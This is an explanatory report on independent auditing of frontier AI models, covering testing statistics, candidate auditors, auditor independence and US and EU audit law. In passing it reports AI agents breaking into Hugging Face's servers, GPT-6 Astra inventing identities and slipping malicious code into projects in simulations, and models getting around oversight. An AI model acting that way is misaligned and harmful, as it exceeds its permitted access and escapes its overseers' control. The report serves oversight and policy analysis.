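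In January 2026 they judged that nobody could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, for three reasons. The first is that an auditor would have to establish that the company has left out nothing important, which is hard when an employee could disable a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Methods of accounting for all of a company's computing power would help expose secret training runs, but they are still immature.

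Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince outsiders is often what thieves and rivals most want. Cryptography might eventually let a company prove facts about a model without revealing it, but secure testing has been tried only on small models that were not in commercial use. Third, a company can change its systems almost instantly, so auditors need automatic ways to detect changes that matter. Brundage and colleagues thought that prompt investment might make level 3 possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027.

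Higher levels mostly protect against error and dishonesty by the company. They help less with problems that neither the company nor the auditor knows about. Brundage and colleagues accept that even at level 3, the best available safety techniques could have unknown weaknesses. An honest developer could give an auditor everything it has, and both could still miss an ability that neither had thought to test.

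### Ten thousand tests without a failure

More testing is a less promising remedy than it seems. Suppose an auditor asks a model 10,000 questions, randomly sampled from what real users ask, and gets no harmful answers. If the tests are independent and the model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*, which gives about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this limit a 95% upper bound, and dividing three by the number of clean tests approximates it.

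If a model has a billion uses a day, a rate of three in 10,000 would mean 300,000 harmful answers daily. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000. To bring the bound down to one a day, the auditor would need about three billion clean tests, as many as the model's total uses over three days.

Developers can use a small test set to forecast risk across a much larger number of questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the chance was tiny, instead of only recording whether it did. The probabilities for the riskiest questions followed a regular pattern as the sample grew, so the researchers could extend it to much larger samples. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse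 were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

Both calculations assume that the test questions resemble real use. They may not for a general-purpose model, because people find new uses for it after the test. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the test set, such as young children talking to a soft toy, and the model gives a harmful answer in a tenth of them, that makes one harmful answer in every 1,000 uses. This is a million a day, over three times the supposed upper limit. The auditor could run another billion tests from the same set and learn nothing about those conversations.

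The bound can fail in other ways too. Ten thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions are not independent tests. Malicious users don't ask questions at random but search for the ones that work. A test also counts only the failures its designers defined, so if nobody defined explaining matches to a child as a harm, the test records that answer as a success.

### How long a finding lasts

An audit can also be accurate when the auditor signs it and misleading soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues say this can happen within days or weeks. The developer may retrain the model, but smaller changes also matter, such as a new standing instruction, a looser filter, or permission to use another tool. FoloToy replaced the model in its Kumma bear, so an audit of the bear when it ran on GPT-4o would have been little use for judging the version sold later.

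Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and withdraw or review the finding when those conditions change. How often auditors should recheck something depends on how fast it changes. A company's management might need a thorough audit once or twice a year, a new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review, and software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. But developers update their systems constantly, and experts don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

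### Auditing the search itself

No auditor can establish that a model has no unknown harms. An auditor can at most conclude that the company has a sound process for finding and fixing such harms. To support that conclusion, the auditor can find out whether testers have the time and freedom to go beyond a fixed list, whether someone who hears a warning has the power to stop a test or a release, and how long earlier problems went unnoticed. An auditor could also check the company's assumptions, such as Anthropic's mistaken belief that its test models had no internet access.

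Critics can reply that this invites box-ticking. If a company writes a policy, schedules meetings and keeps minutes, and the auditor confirms that the documents exist, both have followed the rules without looking any harder for harms. Brundage and colleagues take this risk seriously, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure and lose sight of its purpose. They also worry that audit standards usually take years to revise while AI models change within months.

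One proposal is to fix the goals of an audit and leave the methods open. Auditors would choose their own tests and widen an audit if they found something unexpected. They would also keep some loosely structured red teaming, which can find failures that a standard procedure misses. Another body would inspect the auditors, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat the work.

This answers only part of the objection. The freedom to look beyond the paperwork also lets a lazy auditor do very little, and Brundage and colleagues concede that loose standards would encourage companies to shop around for a favourable opinion.

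A better safeguard would be for an auditor to test the process by planting a flaw in a copy of the model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and seeing whether the company's own testers find it and whether anyone acts on their report. A company could not pass that test with paperwork alone. But somebody has to imagine a flaw before planting it, so a pass is weaker evidence about harms that nobody has imagined.

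For harms nobody can foresee, the best evidence is probably the company's record with real surprises, especially how many it discovered before outsiders did. The incidents of 2026 reflect poorly on both OpenAI and Anthropic by that measure. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI did, and Anthropic reviewed its old test runs only after OpenAI's announcement.

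## Who could do the auditing

At least five parties could audit a model for unforeseen harms: the developer, a private auditor paid by the developer, a government institute, independent researchers together with the people the model affects, and the deployer. None of them has everything a good auditor would have, namely information about the model, the skill to test it, independence from the developer, knowledge of how people really use the model, and enough power to make the developer fix any problems found.

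| Candidate | Information | Skill | Independence | Coverage of real uses | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fullest of all | High | None | Good on its own servers, poor for downloaded copies | Complete |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract allows | High, but few people have it | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Limited | Can publish, or refuse to approve |
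| Government institute | Whatever the developer or the law provides | High for security risks | Free of the developer, not of politicians | Limited to the risks it picks | Depends on the law |
| Researchers and affected people | The public product, or downloaded weights | Uneven | High | The widest | Mostly publicity |
| Deployer | Its own product and customers | Often low | Mixed, since it sells the product | Detailed, for one product | Can withdraw the product or change supplier |

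### The developer

The developer knows the most about its model and can act the fastest. It can test the model during training, read its own server logs, and cancel a release the same day. Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins without needing anyone's permission, whereas an outsider would have had to learn that the logs existed, ask for them, and wait for access.

The main objection to developers auditing their own models is that they also decide what everybody else gets to know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded this in September 2026, writing that although the company's model documentation runs to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

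Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a good example, because an outside evaluator saw both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, and readers could not tell that it had been omitted.

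An honest developer can also fail to foresee what its customers will do. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. People had assumed that models which only produce text could not do this. No internal auditor had foreseen or tested for it, even though OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-3.5 included continuous monitoring.

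### A private auditor

An outside firm can examine confidential records without publishing them and can probably hire specialists faster than a government can. Brundage and colleagues want a market of such auditors, both commercial and non-profit. The public would not have to rely on companies "checking their own homework" or on governments having all the necessary expertise.

The main objection is that an auditor who depends on the developer for fees or access has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. But it concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund this work. The announcement describes a deal in which Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt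 AI, so it knows how they use models, but it also has an interest in those businesses trusting the models.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, avoids the problem of fees. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they let it use their models for free, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In November 2026 it published the results of an unusually deep investigation of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding around fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks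 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they were far from certain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still give its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Outside experts might have read it differently, but they can't check it.

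METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani also quote METR's judgment that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with too small a sample, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An auditor afraid of losing its access would probably have withheld some of these criticisms.

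In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that it is. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The lack of authority seems the most serious problem, because METR could deal with friendships by sending different people, but it could not have stayed if Anthropic had told it to leave.

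Anthropic has since offered firmer terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look “Under the Hood”* (2026, in Ukrainian). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

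Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority and the bank can't remove them. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that could close part of this gap. Its five principles are testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, risk assessments, a limit on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Legislation of this kind could require developers to admit evaluators whom they now invite voluntarily. It would do less for the evaluators' independence if developers could still choose and pay them.

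### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on that point comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat already required certain plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the client by reporting too much pollution.

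The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a friendly one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the auditor found.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
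- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

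The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a fairly modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the fear of a back-check.

AI auditors would face the same temptation, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more honest than the auditors in Gujarat. But several things that made the scheme work there are missing in AI. The law sets a numerical limit on a plant's emissions, and a second inspector can check the first reading by measuring the same chimney again. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature given the state of the science on whether humans could lose control of AI. There are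 no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. There are few leading AI developers and few people qualified to audit them, so a random draw might assign a developer the same auditor every year. The regulator in Gujarat could punish a plant that broke the limit, whereas a voluntary AI audit may have no consequences.

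The largest difference is that the auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure and lied about it, while AI auditors would also have to look for harms nobody has foreseen. Paying them from a central pool would remove a reason to hide harms but wouldn't help them think of new ones. The experiment's results therefore apply best to claims that a second auditor can check by repeating the work, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or whether the company had its monitoring switched on during tests. For the open-ended search, auditors could perhaps earn a bonus for finding flaws planted in a copy of the model, instead of one for accuracy.

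### A government institute

A public body can do the testing without the developer's money. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, and its latest results show how good such a body can be at this. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which its designers had secured carefully, without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing.

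The test ran with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. It therefore measured what the model can do, and a company can't use it to estimate how likely a member of the public is to break into its network with the version on sale. An auditor looking for hidden abilities is right to switch the safeguards off, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model without its safeguards.

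The UK AISI studies what models tend to do as well as what they can do. In the institute's September simulations, which involved no real projects, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Constantin (2026) reports that this kind of attack occurred in 29.2% of the simulations (*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

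A government can also warn people who have never dealt with the developer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. A private auditor could publish the same advice, but fewer people would listen.

The main objection to a state auditor is that it would look for the harms that worry the government. Cyberattacks are a more obvious priority for a security institute than a teddy bear that discusses matches. The institute is also a research organisation inside a government department. OpenAI can't dismiss the institute's staff, but ministers who want AI investment could cut its budget or give it other work. Testing models well also wouldn't give the institute power over developers. A parliament would have to give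 it, or a regulator that acts on its findings, the right to demand a model and delay its release.

### Independent researchers and the people affected

Outsiders are numerous and use models in ways no test designer would list. PIRG found Kumma's faults by talking to it, and Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents on its own servers. Anthropic seems to value that experience, since it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models.

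Affected people can also say what counts as a harm. Manheim and colleagues observe that people whom algorithms have treated unjustly rarely help write audit standards. A parent, for example, would probably have thought to ask a talking toy about matches before a security engineer did.

These outsiders take a legal risk when they test a model properly, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the developer's terms of service usually forbid that. The developer may suspend the researcher's account. It might also sue, for example under laws against computer hacking, and even the possibility of a lawsuit discourages people from starting.

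Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue people who test in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for testing. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that developers don't admit only the researchers they like.

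A promise from one company binds only that company, and prosecutors could still bring charges. There is also a risk that criminals will call themselves researchers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect testers only if they follow established good practice, so someone who copied private data out of curiosity would remain liable. (Whether developers themselves should have a safe harbour from lawsuits is a separate question.)

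Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. Software companies have had procedures for receiving such reports for decades, and many pay for reports of security holes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose models, covering all kinds of flaws, not only security ones. Researchers would file standard reports that identify the system and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would run programmes to receive the reports and protect the people who send them. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone it concerns.

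The centre matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others. If PIRG had told only FoloToy about the bear, other toymakers using GPT-4o would not have heard about the problem. Telling only OpenAI would still have left out toymakers using other developers' models.

The main objection to relying on outsiders is that they usually get involved late and have little access. They can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and they may find a flaw only after it has hurt someone. Volunteers also follow their own interests, so some uses will get plenty of attention and others none. Their power comes mostly from publicity, which quickly led OpenAI to cut off FoloToy, but a less famous supplier might have ignored the complaint.

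### The deployer

A deployer knows its own use of the model better than anyone else does. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can compare the summaries with the originals, and its doctors know which mistakes would be dangerous. If they find one, the hospital can stop using the model the same day. Similarly, FoloToy could have asked a few parents to test its AI teddy bear for an hour.

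The main objection to deployers doing more auditing is that most lack the access and skill. They may not even notice when the supplier changes the model. A deployer also wants to sell its product, so it isn't a neutral judge, and its audit covers only that product. It has some power because it can change supplier, but a small customer can't make a large developer retrain a model.

Deployers could instead insist on seeing somebody else's audit before they buy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that buyers need to know who carried out an assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from the demand, but the advice is sensible. One new scheme combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which are repeated every quarter. A buyer who reads a good report on a supplier's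 agents still has to test what happens when children, patients or customers use them.

### Keeping auditors independent

Developers will probably go on using private auditors, since governments and volunteers can't do all the work. Most ideas for keeping these auditors honest come from other industries.

A central fund could pay the auditors, as in Gujarat, and a levy on developers could finance it. Whoever runs the fund could also assign the auditors, by lottery or by matching their skills to the system. For AI, a lottery among a few qualified teams is probably better than one open to all applicants, because auditors need the skill to do the work as well as honesty. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until those exist, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms of engagement,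 which would make it harder for a developer to shop around.

They also want cooling-off periods, a minimum wait before someone can move between a developer and its auditor. This stops auditors from treating a developer gently in the hope of a job there. In a small field, though, the wait could seriously reduce the supply of auditors, because many of the people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for a company that builds one.

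Accreditation would address whether auditors have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate, with separate endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in cybersecurity could not automatically sign off on a model's effects on mental health. The White House accord of September 2026 shows why someone needs to set rules for auditors. Desai notes that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Apparently, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them favourably itself.

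Auditors also need oversight, and the usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB. American accountants largely regulated themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to set standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and punish bad audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

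Under the PCAOB, American companies still choose and pay their auditors, so its inspectors have to catch the results of a conflict of interest that Gujarat's central pool removed. An AI overseer could both run such a pool and inspect the auditors.

Manheim and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, worry that fixed standards soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to read and generate images. Manheim and colleagues think writing more standards can even do harm, because competing and outdated ones accumulate and companies can choose among them. They propose a permanent audit standards board that keeps revising its methods, and they want both the people who benefit from a model and those it harms to have a say in what auditors examine. The board would have auditors examine the whole development process and the company's safety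 culture. Aviation inspectors, for instance, assess safety culture by asking employees how important safety is in their work.

A board like this could add a test soon after someone discovers a new use such as AutoGPT. But it would still be reacting to the discovery, and it could fall under the influence of the companies that know most about the technology. Giving affected people seats on the board would help counter that influence if they have the time and technical support to argue with engineers.

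An overseer might also reduce the harm done by redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Under that arrangement, a regulator could have checked whether the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment supported METR's conclusions. This wouldn't answer Cotra's objection that safety standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. A few officials with clearance can check whether METR read the evidence correctly, but they are less likely than a large number of outside scientists to notice something that METR and Anthropic both missed.

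## Which audits the law requires

Few of the safeguards that would keep an auditor independent of a developer are law. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only American state that requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. The European Union requires developers to test such models, and its code of practice calls for outside evaluators as well. Six American companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of the year.

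Three state laws cover general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train: the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Only the Illinois law requires the company to hire an outsider to check its compliance.

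| Regime | Who must undergo an audit | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | Nothing automatic, but the state can seek a penalty for the breach |
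| California and New York | Nobody | The developer, if it uses outside assessors | Whatever the two agree | The public gets a summary of the outsiders' role | Nothing, unless the developer has broken its own framework or misled the public |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers that signed the code, for most new models with systemic risk | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can appoint its own experts | Enough to test the model, including a version with fewer safeguards | The AI Office | The developer must reduce an unacceptable risk, and the European Commission can restrict or recall the model |
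| White House accord | The six signatories | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board oversees the findings | The company's own team deals with it |

### Illinois

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires the framework, a public report on each new model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly than the Act does, as covering the Act's obligations generally.

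The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. These rules don't remove the problem found in Gujarat, where auditors wanted to keep their clients. The Act doesn't clearly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, although the report must disclose any conflicts of interest.

Under the Illinois Act, the auditor may see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies. The Act doesn't mention running tests on the model. An auditor could argue that tests are necessary, but a report could apparently meet every requirement even if the auditor never used the model. The Act therefore requires mostly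 a governance audit, which is unlikely to uncover a dangerous ability.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security information. The Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted copy, but legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some, because it exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests.

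If the auditor finds a material breach, they must explain it in the report and can recommend improvements. The developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations or withdraw a model. But breaching its own framework violates the Act, so the auditor's findings may be evidence for the attorney general. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to breach.

### California and New York

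California and New York require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also summarise, in the report on each new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could presumably write that they were not involved at all. But if it promises outside testing in its framework and then skips it, it has broken the law in both states.

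New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's Act lets the new state office that administers it consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably use this power to make developers publish more about outside tests they have already had, but ordering an audit would probably exceed it. *Show Your Work* also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby's fight against the Illinois law.

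California's approach depends on the state checking what companies disclose. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly, but they conclude that California will need more capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, officials can confirm that a developer has published a framework but will struggle to tell whether its contents are true.

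### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by red teaming, and to assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't require an independent auditor.

The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused to sign in 2025. A signatory must test a new model for systemic risks itself and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the outside tests only if the model is similar to one already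 shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code is more specific than Illinois law about access to the model. Evaluators should get enough time and computing power. Where appropriate, they should also get access to the model's internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards. After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access. It can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow the agreed rules. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer that finds an unacceptable risk has to reduce it before going ahead.

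The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. No other regime in the table lets a public authority choose the evaluator. But this power is for particular investigations, and developers will still pick the evaluators for most outside testing.

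### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 contained four commitments without dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

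*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. It is also unclear what the auditors will do. According to Desai, outsiders would assess whether a company's controls work under the accord, but would monitor the safety of its models under the December statement. The first could be a yearly review of documents, while the second would need continuous access to the models. A company could meet the deadline under either reading by signing a contract on 31 December.

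Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a congressional bill released in June would go further, requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year while suspending state laws on AI development.

### Two hundred small fires

A hypothetical case can test how these regimes handle a harm they do not list. Suppose a dozen toymakers put the same advanced model into talking toys. Over a year, 200 children in different towns follow the model's instructions for lighting matches and suffer serious burns.

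The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
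- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The toy case falls outside this definition for several reasons. Two hundred children is above the threshold of 50, but the fires are separate incidents and involve matches rather than nuclear weapons. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. An Illinois auditor could therefore correctly report full compliance. Even a far larger disaster would fall outside the definition if nobody could have foreseen it.

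The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, because it was a cyberattack by models acting on their own. The damage OpenAI disclosed was far below $1 billion, but frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. An auditor could therefore ask whether the company followed its procedures after the warnings in May, and could uncover a weakness without having predicted the attack. This is probably the Illinois audit's best chance of catching an unforeseen harm.

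The EU is more likely to notice the burns. The code names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or safety, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The AI Act counts actual harm as well as reasonably foreseeable harm, so the first fires could be evidence of a risk that nobody had anticipated. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can explain how to light a match, so the Commission might well decide that the risk from the toys isn't systemic.

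According to the White House's December statement, one aim of the accord's controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That aim would cover a break-in by a method nobody had thought of, because it describes the result without limiting the cause. It would not cover the toys, because they did not break into anything.

### Private verifiers with a state licence

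California's S.B. 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given private auditors official status by letting the attorney general designate them to certify AI models. Later proposals call such bodies independent verification organisations. An applicant would submit a plan describing the risks it would check for, the standards it would apply and how it would monitor developers after certifying them. The state would examine the plan and the applicant's independence from the industry, and could withdraw the designation if the verifier did its job badly.

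Such a verifier would have much more power than an Illinois auditor, who checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A licensed verifier would write the standards as well as apply them, and a court would have to consider its certificate. An early version of S.B. 813 offered certified developers a defence against some injury claims, which was their main reason to take part.

The idea resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition might produce better tests than a legislature could write, but it might also produce lenient ones if developers choose the least demanding regulator. The scheme therefore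 depends on whether the government can tell that a private regulator is failing.

Goals set as outcomes work better for unforeseen harms. If a verifier could lose its licence when models it certified injure too many people, the 200 burned children would count against it even though no list mentioned toys. It would therefore have a reason to watch hospital reports and test for harms its plan left out. But the state would learn of the danger only after children were injured, and someone would have to trace the fires to the model.

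### What an auditor owes the public

The Transparency Coalition, an American advocacy group, predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. If courts treat AI auditors the same way, members of the public will find it hard to sue them for careless work.

The leading case is *Ultramares v Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accountants Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and supplied 32 signed copies of the balance sheet. They knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders, but not which lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent and its staff had falsified the books. Ultramares relied on the accounts to lend Stern money, and lost it when Stern went bankrupt.

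A jury found the accountants negligent, but they did not have to pay damages for it. Judge Cardozo limited accountants' liability for negligence mainly to the client because he feared that a small mistake could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, which an auditor can commit by certifying accounts without genuinely believing they are accurate.

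Many American courts have since extended the duty to a limited group of people the auditor knows the client wants to inform. In Illinois, accountants are generally liable to outsiders only if they knew the client mainly intended the work to benefit or influence those outsiders. Anyone can read an AI audit on a public website, so its readers are the indeterminate class that worried Cardozo.

An exception in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, might help them. When someone has a public duty to provide information, their liability extends to losses suffered by the people the duty is meant to protect. A victim could argue that the Illinois audit exists to protect the public. The auditor could reply that the developer has the duty to obtain and publish the report, and that the Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations. No court has ruled on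 this, but the auditor's argument looks stronger.

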